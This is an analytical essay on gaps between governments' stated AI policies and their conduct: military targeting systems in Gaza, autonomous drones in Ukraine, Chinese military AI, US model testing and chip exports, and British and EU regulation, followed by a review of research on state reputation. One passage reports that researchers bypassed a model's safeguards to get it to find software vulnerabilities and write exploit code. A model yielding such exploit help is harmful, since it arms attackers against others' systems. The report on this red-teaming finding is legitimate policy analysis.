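Israel's army has said that its analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the requirements of international law and army directives. Most of the evidence that analysts have not done this comes from former and serving soldiers.

In November 2023 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on the Gospel, a system that recommends buildings to attack. The Israeli army had already acknowledged the Gospel and promoted it as a way to produce targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had said that such a system produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 Gaza war, compared with about 50 a year in the past.

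Abraham's second investigation, *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza* (April 2024), draws on interviews with six intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said that Lavender, a system that marks people as targets, scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, using signs such as frequently changing phones or being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant. Commanders chose the score above which a person became a target. At its peak, the list of targets contained as many as 37,000 people.

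About two weeks into the war, according to these officers, staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying data. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that pace, the officer in the earlier example could approve all 200 targets in just over an hour. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

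The army replied that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its information systems are "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process".

Part of that denial is hard to believe. In a lecture at Tel Aviv University in February 2023, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, described a machine-learning tool that uses known militants to find others who resemble them. He said the army had used it in 2021 to find commanders of Hamas missile squads. He also said that people made the decisions, which supports the other half of the army's position. Most readers would have understood the denial to mean that no such tool existed, though the army might argue that the software only suggests names and an analyst identifies the terrorist.

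Later reporting supported another of the officers' claims, that the army accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant. The New York Times reported in December 2024, after interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials, that an order on October 7, 2023, had let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians. The army acknowledged changing its rules after the Hamas attack that day but said it had followed the law.

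The evidence for the 20-second review is weaker. It comes from very few people, who were describing the first weeks of the war and one class of target, and other units may have checked more carefully. The army's approval records could show how typical the short review was and why practice differed from stated policy. If commanders dropped the independent check, as the officers said, the army's orders contradicted its public statements, which suggests deceit. If the directives still required the check and tired officers skipped it, practice drifted from policy and their superiors tolerated it.

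### Drones that complete an attack alone

In Ukraine, the main reason for giving drones more autonomy has been jamming. An operator normally flies a small attack drone by watching its video, and the signal is most likely to fail in the last few hundred metres, where the drone is low and close to enemy jammers. With *terminal guidance*, the operator marks a target on the screen while the link still works. Software then tracks the target from frame to frame and steers the drone into it, even if the signal fails.

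Terminal guidance is compatible with most definitions of human control because a person has still chosen the target. However, the operator may be unable to call off the attack, and the software could lose the marked vehicle and follow another. A drone that searches an area and picks its own target operates with much less human control.

There is good evidence that terminal guidance is widely used. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in March 2025 that it could raise the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. In July 2025, the company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract.

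Evidence that drones choose their own targets is weaker. In October 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its drones had carried out attacks on a small scale without an operator, and that their software could recognise 64 types of Russian military equipment. Manufacturers have a commercial reason to exaggerate, and nobody published video or records to confirm the claim. Bondar's study, well over a year later, found that Ukraine was not yet regularly using fully autonomous weapons.

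Ukraine's government has been open about moving toward fully autonomous weapons. Mykhailo Fedorov, then its digital minister, told the Associated Press in January 2023 that fully autonomous killer drones were "a logical and inevitable next step". On the public evidence, Ukraine's conduct has mostly matched its statements.

Russia has told the UN talks that people should keep control of weapons, but that each state should decide what form that control takes. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency published an analysis of the V2U, a Russian attack drone that it said could search for and select targets by itself. The agency identified an American Nvidia processor inside, powerful enough to run image-recognition software. Wreckage can show what a drone was capable of, but it seldom shows whether an operator chose the target on a particular flight. Ukraine is also at war with Russia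 and has a strong motive to portray Russian weapons as lawless.

Even if the description is right, Russia has probably not violated its stated policy, since it could count the launch as human control. The evidence therefore shows more about Russia's position, which is loose enough to permit almost anything, than about its conduct.

### China's calls for restraint

China has asked other countries for restraint more explicitly than the United States or Russia has. Its December 2021 position paper for the UN called on states, especially major powers, to develop military AI prudently, keep weapons under human control and "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage".

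China's leaders have been just as open at home about wanting these weapons. Xi Jinping told the Communist Party congress in October 2022 that China would speed up the development of unmanned and intelligent combat forces. Much of the apparent gap is between public statements made to different audiences. The statements do not strictly contradict each other, since a country can build weapons quickly and still intend to keep people in charge of them.

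Procurement records show that the Chinese military acts on the second statement. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), identified 343 AI contracts among the military's purchases from 2020 and estimated that the military spent at least $1.6 billion a year on AI. A later CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), found 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. The two studies cover different periods and collected their records differently, so the higher count is not evidence of an eightfold increase.

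These records have other limits. The army does not publish its most sensitive contracts, so contracts for autonomous weapons may be missing. Suppliers have a reason to call ordinary software intelligent. A contract award shows what the army ordered, which may differ from what it received or now uses.

Chinese military research is better evidence of ambitions and doubts than of practice, and the researchers do not speak for the government. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed in 2025 that their system, based on the Chinese model DeepSeek, had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. Checking that much analysis would take a commander longer than the time saved. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick's review of dozens of Chinese journal articles for CSET, found defence experts who shared foreign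 critics' worries and doubted that the army's AI would be trustworthy enough for combat.

China usually responds to foreign concern about its armed forces by saying that its defence policy is defensive. This does not address how its officers use AI, and China has published much less about that than Israel or the United States has. It also has not fought a recent war in which soldiers or wreckage could have supplied evidence. China is clearly buying military AI, which its stated policy permits, but outsiders cannot determine from contracts and journal articles whether it keeps people in control of these systems.

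## Pledges and practice in civilian AI policy

What governments do about civilian AI is usually easier to check than what their armed forces do with AI, because laws have start dates and the public notices when a company withdraws a model. The United States, Britain, the European Union and China have all departed in some way from what they announced, but not all of them broke a promise.

### Model testing in the United States

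President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), told agencies to design a "voluntary framework" for testing frontier AI. Developers could ask whether a model's hacking abilities made it a "covered frontier model". They could then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government would help choose. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test. The order states that nothing in its section on the framework authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

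Ten days later the government applied export controls to two models Anthropic had released that week, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. The company could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could do the same. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models, so others with access to the report could repeat the test. It also trained a filter that it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time.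 The government lifted the controls on June 30, and users regained access the next day.

Anthropic then promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models, along with staff and compute for testing them. Some of this continued earlier work, but the offer at least matched the voluntary framework's terms, and it came just after the government had shown that it could take a product off the market.

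OpenAI had a similar experience without a formal order. On June 26, it limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the government cleared a broad launch in early July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that every release now faces the threat of export controls, which makes the framework voluntary "in name only". The think tank regularly criticizes Trump but accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It objects that no statute sets the conditions and no outsider can review the decisions.

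The government did not strictly break its word, because the disclaimer limits only what that section of the order authorises, and the power to control exports comes from other laws. Just Security, a legal journal, points out that the order could not have created a licensing system anyway without a basis in statute. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that export law may be a weak basis too, partly because in 2025 the Commerce Department rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have put model weights on its control list.

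The government's conduct was therefore stricter than its stated policy. Unlike American restraint over nuclear weapons, which limited the government's own actions, this restraint limited companies after the government had suggested that it would not hold them back. People who worry about frontier AI may welcome the result, but a developer that had planned a launch around the disclaimer would feel misled.

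The most likely explanation is that the government had powers it had not mentioned and used them when a specific danger seemed to appear. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, saw the order as an attempt to reconcile the administration's dislike of regulation with its recognition that advanced AI threatens national security. The administration had already hesitated over this, abruptly postponing a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The sudden response to Amazon's report looks more like improvisation than Brunsson's pattern, in which a government satisfies opponents of regulation with what it says and supporters with what it does. To see that pattern here, we would need some sign that the disclaimer was meant to quiet opposition to the controls.

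The framework is still secret. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that only participating companies would get the details. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text on September 1, and more than two dozen organisations from the left and right also asked for its release, according to Semafor.

On October 30 the government refused to release 30 records, totaling 60 pages, about its AI framework. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index of those records. One is a seven-page framework dated July 31, and 28 are messages telling AI companies which partners the government had cleared to use a model before release. The earliest message is from June 25, more than a month before the date on the framework, so officials seem to have been deciding who could use new models before they had finished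 writing the rules.

The government says that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and that the lists of partners come from companies' confidential customer lists. The second reason is plausible, and a hacking threshold might also be worth hiding. There is less apparent reason to hide what a developer has to do or how it can appeal. Conner (2026) adds in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders cannot tell which models the framework covers, or whether it stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments. Without the text, they also cannot tell whether the framework is as voluntary on paper as the order promised.

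### Chips for China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 likewise called for denying foreign adversaries access to advanced compute. But that same month, his administration began licensing sales to China of Nvidia's H20, which it had restricted in April. Nvidia had weakened the chip to comply with earlier limits. In August the administration announced that the government would take 15% of the proceeds, but later that month Nvidia said the government had not issued a regulation to that effect, according to Fortune (2025).

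The larger change came on December 8, 2025, when Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, with 25% going to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, announced the rule that followed in January in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Officials would now review licence applications case by case, rather than presume that they would refuse them. The bureau said the sales would "strengthen national security". Nvidia's newest chips remained off limits.

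Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) gives figures that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on November 19, 2026. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies sought licences to ship 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and the US government approved 879,000, about a quarter. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD could buy a combined 272,000 of these. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it says have links to the Chinese military.

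Far fewer chips seem to have arrived than were approved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the committee's records are marked "Approved, not shipped". In February an American official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, and in July another said that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland and Hong Kong. Sales then picked up. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, under licence in its latest quarter before it stopped shipping them. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips, or roughly a tenth of the number approved.

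The low number of deliveries is weak evidence that the United States mostly kept to its old policy, because Chinese authorities had discouraged their companies from buying Nvidia's chips. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Licences are a better measure of American policy than deliveries, which are more useful for measuring what China gained.

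China also gets smuggled chips that no licence covers. On the day Trump announced the H200 sales, prosecutors unsealed a smuggling case involving $160 million of Nvidia chips, according to Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift*. The total number smuggled is very uncertain. In 2025, researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If the median is about right, China may have obtained more chips illegally that year than it bought under the new licences in Nvidia's latest quarter.

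Smuggling creates a gap between policy and practice because the government lacks the capacity to stop it, since it wants to do so and says it is stepping up enforcement. The licences openly reverse the policy. The administration argues that Chinese developers who depend on American chips are less of a threat than ones who buy from Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. On that view, selling slightly older chips serves the original aim.

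The House Select Committee on China (2025) disagreed in a letter that December. It argued that controls on chipmaking equipment and memory had kept Chinese factories from making advanced AI chips at scale, and that Huawei had relied on chips it obtained illegally from Taiwan. If Chinese factories can't meet demand, American chips would mostly add to China's compute rather than replace Huawei's chips. The administration's argument gets stronger if Huawei catches up. The administration's motives are also hard to judge, because the government takes a quarter of the proceeds and so has a reason to approve sales whatever their effect on security.

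Members of Congress have resisted the change. In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill to restrict such exports, and the White House opposed the bill (Roll Call, 2026). The United States can therefore have two policies on chips at once, and foreign governments have to guess which will last.

### Britain's promised AI law

In its manifesto for the July 2024 general election, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour won easily. Two weeks later, in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, the new government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for these companies. The accompanying list of bills did not include one on AI.

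Ministers kept saying that a bill would come, but in early 2025 newspapers reported that they had delayed it, partly to avoid a dispute with the new Trump administration. That February Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, and renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. By June ministers were talking about a broader bill that would also cover copyright and take longer. As of early December 2026, nearly two and a half years after the election, Britain still has no law specifically for the most powerful models.

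The same sentence of the manifesto promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes, and Parliament passed that ban in 2025. The different politics of the two pledges helps explain why only one was kept. Banning deepfakes was popular, offended no powerful ally and put off few investors. Binding rules for frontier developers would fall mainly on a few American companies whose investment and goodwill the government wanted. Parliament is able to pass AI laws, and there is no good evidence that Labour was insincere in 2024. The promise to regulate frontier developers seems to have become harder to keep after the party had received credit for making it, and the government neglected it without formally dropping it.

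Even without a law, the government tests frontier models through the AI Security Institute, often before release. The institute has become one of the most capable public bodies of its kind, but developers give it access voluntarily. It could not force a company to grant access, or stop one from releasing a model that the institute thought dangerous.

In a speech on November 30, 2026, which his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to win support for a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Business Quarter reported that he wants to agree international principles before introducing a British bill, although a parliamentary committee had called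 for one in September.

The government has put the harder task first. A domestic law needs only a majority in Parliament, which Labour has had since 2024, whereas the G20 works by consensus among governments that include the United States, China and Russia. There is a reasonable case for this order, because the companies that matter are mostly American and Chinese. British rules alone would not cover much of what they do, and developers might respond by releasing their models later in Britain or not at all. Still, a bill requiring independent checks and incident reports from developers in Britain would cover two of the compact's four subjects without waiting for other governments.

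### Delays to the EU's AI Act

The European Union did pass a law, the AI Act, which took effect on August 1, 2024, with different start dates for different duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for "high-risk" AI, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member governments agreed on new dates.

| Rules | Original date | Later date |
|---|---|---|
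| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2, 2025 | No change |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | No change |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The Commission had recently ruled out a delay. In early July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mercedes-Benz, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, answered that there would be no stopping the clock, no grace period and no pause. The Commission proposed the delay four and a half months later.

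The main reason it gave was that companies could not yet know how to comply. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems include accuracy, robustness and human oversight, but it leaves the technical detail to standards. Two European standards bodies were supposed to finish these in 2025 but were late. Many member states had also missed the deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the rules. A small maker of hiring software would have had to guess what "accurate" required, and either spend money on the wrong tests or risk a fine.

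More than a hundred campaign groups opposed the wider package of changes. Critics of the delay argued that the high-risk rules protect people when they are most vulnerable, such as when applying for a job or benefits. They also said the delay punishes companies that prepared on time, and that a legislature that gives in to lobbying once will face more of it.

The delay also has a lasting effect, because the Act generally does not apply to a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin, unless the provider later changes its design significantly. A company that starts selling a CV-screening tool in January 2027 would have had to comply from the first sale under the original dates. Now it may never have to, as long as it leaves the design mostly unchanged. (Systems that public authorities use must comply by 2030.) Vendors therefore have sixteen more months to release exempt products,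 and a reason to release them before the rules begin.

A lack of capacity explains most of this gap, though some of it was the Commission's fault. The Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, much as US agencies missed deadlines for managing their own AI. The EU could have kept the date and promised not to fine anyone until the standards were ready, so pressure from companies and worries about Europe's competitiveness probably decided how it responded.

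Still, the EU changed its commitment by publicly amending a law after a debate. The duties for general-purpose models, which apply to frontier AI, began on schedule in August 2025, despite requests to postpone them too. Someone who relied on the 2024 text can fairly complain that the EU reversed itself, but not that it deceived them.

### China's plan and its rules at home

On July 26, 2025, at a conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang presented China's Global AI Governance Action Plan. It has 13 points, including support for open-source AI, help for developing countries, a larger role for the United Nations, risk testing, and ways to trace AI services to prevent misuse. Most of the plan's verbs are soft, such as "explore" and "promote". Li also proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation.

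China has done much of what the plan describes. Five weeks after the plan's release, rules took effect that require online services to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, both visibly and in the file's metadata. The regulator has enforced them, and said in February 2026 that it had penalised more than 13,000 accounts over unlabelled AI content. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have released many powerful models for anyone to download. The plan backed a UN scientific panel and a UN dialogue on AI, and China joined the consensus that created both in August 2025.

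Some of the plan's commitments were as easy to meet as the G7's pledge to sustain AI investment. China had issued the labelling rules in March 2025, four months before the plan, and its companies were already releasing open models for commercial reasons.

The gap is clearer on safety. China has had binding rules for public chatbots since August 2023. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register the service, and 346 services had registered by the end of March 2025. Companies therefore need approval before release, a requirement of the kind the American order disclaimed. But the tests are mostly about content. A 2024 standard called for at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and the first group of risks concerns violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining the political system. The others include discrimination,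 commercial wrongdoing and breaches of privacy.

These rules apply only to models that companies offer to the public in China. A developer could therefore train a system with dangerous hacking abilities and run it in its laboratory without registering it. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework discusses such dangers, and the September 2025 version warns that people could lose control of AI. But the framework is guidance, and companies face no penalty under it.

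Selective enforcement explains this better than deceit does. The Communist Party has long treated uncontrolled speech as a threat, so it already had a regulator, a registration system and experienced staff to deal with chatbots. It has no comparable institutions for frontier risks, and strict rules might slow companies that are competing with American ones. Chinese officials may be sincere when they tell foreigners that they worry about losing control of AI, but the system they have built at home mostly addresses uncontrolled speech.

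### National security exemptions

Some conduct that seems to contradict an AI law falls outside the law's scope, so it is not a gap between policy and practice. The EU's AI Act exempts systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a government agency or a private contractor. The EU's treaties leave national security to each member state, so the EU had limited power to cover these systems. An intelligence service that scans crowds for terrorists with a tool the Act would ban for the police is therefore not breaking the Act or a promise by its government.

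The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption. If the same service lends the tool to police officers looking for burglars, the Act applies to that use. A company that sells one product to both armies and shops also has to comply. A government could try to avoid the Act by calling ordinary policing national security, but the EU's highest court has some power to stop this. In a 2020 case on phone and internet records, it held that a state cannot put a measure outside EU law merely by saying that it protects national security. However, someone has to learn about the tool before they can sue, and intelligence services rarely disclose which tools they use.

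In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. Britain, the EU and the United States signed it on the first day. Governments need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that those activities still follow international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. The treaty excludes national defence entirely, with no such condition.

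Supporters of these exemptions can argue that governments would not have signed without them, and that other laws still bind their security agencies. Critics answer that security agencies' use of AI can do people the most harm and is the hardest for the public to see. Both arguments are reasonable, but the critics are objecting to what governments promised, since a state that uses the exemption as written is following its stated policy.

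## What past gaps do to the credibility of new agreements

A government's past gaps between policy and conduct matter to a new agreement if they change what the other parties expect it to do. Leaders often assume they do. In 1950 President Truman argued that failing to respond to the invasion of South Korea would invite aggression elsewhere, and his secretary of state, Dean Acheson, was certain American credibility was at stake. Scholars have long argued about whether such fears are justified, partly because they have studied different kinds of commitment, such as promises to repay debt and threats to fight.

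### What lenders and allies remember

Sovereign debt is a good place to start because loans leave records and no international court can make a government repay. Michael Tomz (2007) used archives in nine countries to study three centuries of lending. He found that investors judged governments by their records, and thought better or worse of a borrower when it acted contrary to their expectations. He found little evidence that creditors had forced governments to repay by threatening military action, imposing trade sanctions or agreeing to refuse defaulters new loans.

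*Beyond Market Exclusion* (Graf von Luckner and Horn, 2025) measures how long governments are unable to borrow after a default, using data on 54,881 loans and bonds that 120 developing and emerging economies obtained from private foreign creditors between 1970 and 2020. The median was nine months. Earlier researchers had estimated that it typically took three to seven years, but they mostly used national totals, which hide a new loan if the government is repaying other lenders even more.

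Default still reduced governments' access to credit. On average, more than half of a government's private foreign creditors never lent to it again after a default, and many of the new loans came from specialists in lending to troubled governments. New credit fell by 53% on average and took more than a decade to recover fully. Graf von Luckner and Horn controlled for many other differences between borrowers, but governments often default during economic crises, which give lenders a separate reason to hold back. Damage to reputation may therefore not explain the whole fall.

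A state's record also seems to affect its alliances. War on the Rocks' *When the World's at Stake* cites research showing that countries that keep their alliance commitments attract more partners and get better terms. According to *International Reputation and Alliance Portfolios*, states still accept unreliable allies, but they tend to put them in multilateral alliances, which dilute the risk, and to form extra alliances as a hedge. If AI agreements work the same way, a state with a bad record will still be able to join them, but the other parties will offer it worse terms and keep alternatives ready in case it breaks its commitments.

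### What rivals remember

The evidence on resolve, a state's willingness to risk war for its aims, is more disputed. Jonathan Mercer's *Reputation and international politics* (1996), a study of crises before the First World War, argues that a reputation for resolve is not worth fighting for. He thinks that when a rival backs down, leaders usually attribute it to the circumstances and so do not expect the rival to back down next time. In a 2013 article quoted in Appel's *America's Reputation Isn't On The Line* (2013), he added that leaders before and during the Korean War had also worried about their reputations, often mistakenly.

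Daryl Press reached a similar conclusion from archival research. His 2001 thesis, *What causes credibility?*, traces how American and British officials judged Soviet threats over Berlin and Cuba between 1958 and 1962. The Soviet Union repeatedly made threats and then backed down, yet the officials took its threats more seriously over time because its power was growing. They paid little attention to the Soviet Union's reputation, though they worried constantly about their own. *The Credibility of Power* (Press 2004) found that German leaders in the 1930s believed British and French threats when the military balance favoured the Allies, and dismissed them once it favoured Germany. His book *Calculating Credibility* (2005) combines these cases.

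Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, object that Press and Mercer looked for the effects of past conduct in records of what leaders said during crises. Past conduct shapes what leaders believe about a rival's interests, but they have already formed those beliefs by the time a crisis begins and have no need to mention the conduct behind them. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, for example, its foreign minister concluded from Britain's conduct over Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would not fight for the islands. A historian who read only the records from after the invasion would not find this reasoning.

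They therefore looked at who gets challenged in the first place, using a dataset of 2,332 threats, displays and uses of force between states from 1816 to 2001. They marked down a state's reputation when it yielded without using force, and let the mark fade over ten years. After they allowed for power, alliances and how often the state got into disputes, they found that:

- a state that had yielded the previous year was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded for ten years;
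- the increase was about 60% when they left out challenges from the country it had yielded to;
- a state that had yielded over territory was more than 15 times as likely to face another territorial challenge, while yielding over other matters had a much smaller and statistically uncertain effect on such challenges;
- replacing the leader who had yielded made no clear difference.

The fifteenfold increase starts from a very low base, since the dataset contains only about a dozen incidents a year worldwide. A state that yields may also be weak in ways the data don't capture, and its rivals may be responding to that weakness. The dataset is still better evidence than Press's cases on whether a record matters overall, because officials who do not mention the past may have learned from it. Press's cases remain good evidence that power and interests can outweigh a record once a crisis has begun.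 *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, a 2021 review of newer books, describes a step toward consensus that reputation matters, and that it matters more in some conditions than in others.

However, a reputation for resolve is different from a reputation for keeping promises. A government that breaks an arms agreement to build a forbidden weapon might look less trustworthy but more willing to fight. The findings on debt and alliances are therefore more relevant to an agreement to limit AI.

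### Separate reputations in separate fields

Downs and Jones (2002) argue in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* that a state has several reputations. They imagine that you hire a teenager who claims to be an expert programmer, and he fails to build a simple website. If he is new to the neighbourhood, you may decide not to let him look after your house either. But if he has worked for you reliably for years, you will conclude only that he knows less about programming than he thinks.

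Downs and Jones expect a breach to lower other governments' trust in a state's other commitments only if two conditions hold. The same kinds of pressure must affect how hard both commitments are to keep, and the state must value the second commitment no more than the one it broke. When Downs and Jones wrote, the United States was behind on its dues to the United Nations but had paid its bills to NATO, and officials at each organisation planned around the US payment record with their own organisation. Similarly, the United States and its European allies fought a war against Yugoslavia together while quarrelling over the banana trade.

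Governments sometimes respond to a breach in one field by retaliating in another. Downs and Jones treat this as pressure on the offender rather than a loss of trust, so it need not contradict the theory. A state applying pressure picks whatever will hurt the offender most, while one that had lost trust would cut back cooperation where it would suffer most from another breach.

Their argument rests on logic and examples, though Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's results on territory fit it fairly well. The argument also implies, unpleasantly for small states, that a government loses little by breaking its word to a minor partner, because its major partners can reasonably assume that it values them more. Other minor partners can learn more from the breach about how the government might treat them, but they have less power to respond.

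The theory helps identify which past gaps should count against a new AI agreement. China's alleged breaches of its 2015 pledge on commercial cyber theft are relevant to a promise not to steal AI models, because the temptation is similar and both kinds of theft are easy to deny. The late inventories of US civilian agencies are relevant to whether Washington could carry out a complicated reporting duty, but are much weaker evidence of whether it would secretly build a banned system. The second condition limits even the China comparison, because if China came to see an AI agreement as essential to its own safety, its conduct under a pledge it valued less would be a poor guide to whether it would comply. Downs and Jones admit that governments may not be able to draw such fine distinctions.

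### Why the cause of a gap matters

An observer can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, to work out how much to learn from a gap between a state's promises and its conduct. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 70% chance that a state makes its promises in good faith. Suppose also that good-faith states show a gap in 10% of years, because of accidents and confusion, while bad-faith states show one in 50% of years.

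Out of 100 such states, 70 would be acting in good faith and 7 of them would show a gap in a given year. Of the other 30, 15 would. So if the observer sees a gap, the chance that the state is acting in good faith is

7 / (7 + 15) ≈ 32%

Now suppose the state has a clumsy bureaucracy, and good-faith states of this kind show a gap in 40% of years. The calculation becomes 28 / (28 + 15), or about 65%. A gap that would more than halve the observer's trust in a well-run state therefore only slightly reduces trust in a badly run one.

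Disorder also makes good conduct weaker evidence of good faith. A year without a gap between policy and conduct is strong evidence only if a bad-faith state would be much less likely than a good-faith one to have such a year.

| How often good-faith states show a gap | Trust after one gap | Trust after one clean year | Clean years needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of years | 32% | 81% | 4 |
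| 40% of years | 65% | 74% | 12 |

The badly run state is forgiven more easily but takes three times as long to earn a high level of trust. The legal scholar Rachel Brewster argues more generally that reputation does less to secure compliance when past actions are a poor predictor of future ones.

The second result assumes that disorder affects only good-faith states. If disorder also caused accidental gaps in bad-faith states, their gap rate would rise from 50% to about 67%. One gap would then cut trust to 58%, and a clean year would be rarer but exactly as informative as it was for the well-run state. Disorder weakens the evidence of good conduct most when bad-faith states are better organised than sincere ones, as they might be if a tightly controlled unit does the cheating.

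An observer who can find out what caused a particular gap learns much more. Suppose investigators discover a secret order to break the promise, and such orders occur in 1% of years in good-faith states and 30% in bad-faith ones. Trust in the state's good faith then falls from 70% to about 7%, however clumsy its bureaucracy is.

A government accused of a violation has an obvious reason to blame incompetence. Morse and Pratt (2019), who studied how Sweden and Israel answered accusations of torture, argue that governments first deny a violation or call it accidental, then try to persuade their audience that it was minor or that they are committed to following the rules in future. Downs and Jones warn that if other states accept too many excuses, governments will take less care to avoid accidents.

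Grossman and Van Huyck (1988), in *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim*, observe that governments tend to default in identifiably bad times and can usually borrow again soon afterwards. They explain this by treating some defaults as excusable. A lender can check whether a country is in a recession, but a foreign government would find it much harder to check whether a forbidden AI training run was an official decision or the work of a careless laboratory.

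### What exposed hypocrisy costs

Henry Farrell and Martha Finnemore argued in "The End of Hypocrisy" (2013) that exposing a gap can do harm even when people already knew about it. Bayes' rule implies that those people should learn nothing from the exposure. Farrell and Finnemore were writing after Chelsea Manning, a US soldier, leaked hundreds of thousands of American diplomatic cables and military reports, and Edward Snowden leaked documents on electronic spying. In Good Authority's *The U.S. Is Losing Its Hypocrisy Advantage*, Farrell explains that other leaders often knew the United States was not living up to its ideals but found it convenient to say nothing. The leaked documents made it impossible for them to keep pretending not to know.

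His example is Brazil, whose government probably suspected that the United States was spying on it. President Dilma Rousseff wanted closer economic ties, and she could ignore the spying while it was only suspected. After Snowden's documents became public, she cancelled a state visit to Washington and denounced the spying at the United Nations, because doing nothing would have looked humiliating to Brazilian voters.

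In *Hypocrisy Hype*, an exchange with Farrell and Finnemore, Michael Cohen of the Century Foundation disputed both that the United States was hypocritical and that hypocrisy harmed it. He thought the cables Manning leaked mostly showed American officials saying the same things in private as in public. He also quoted Robert Gates, the defence secretary at the time, who said that governments deal with the United States "because it's in their interest", whether or not they trust it. Cohen predicted that American spying would not lead Germany to leave NATO or Brazil to give up its economic ties with the United States.

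Farrell and Finnemore replied that the hypocrisies of different governments used to support each other but now clashed. They expected Europe to pass laws that would penalise American companies for sharing Europeans' data with the US government.

Later events partly supported each side. Rousseff went to Washington in June 2015, less than two years after cancelling a visit, and Germany stayed in NATO. But in October 2015, in a case that arose from Snowden's disclosures, the EU's highest court struck down the main arrangement for sending Europeans' personal data to American companies. It struck down the replacement in 2020. The exposure did lasting damage in the field it concerned and little elsewhere, as Downs and Jones would have predicted.

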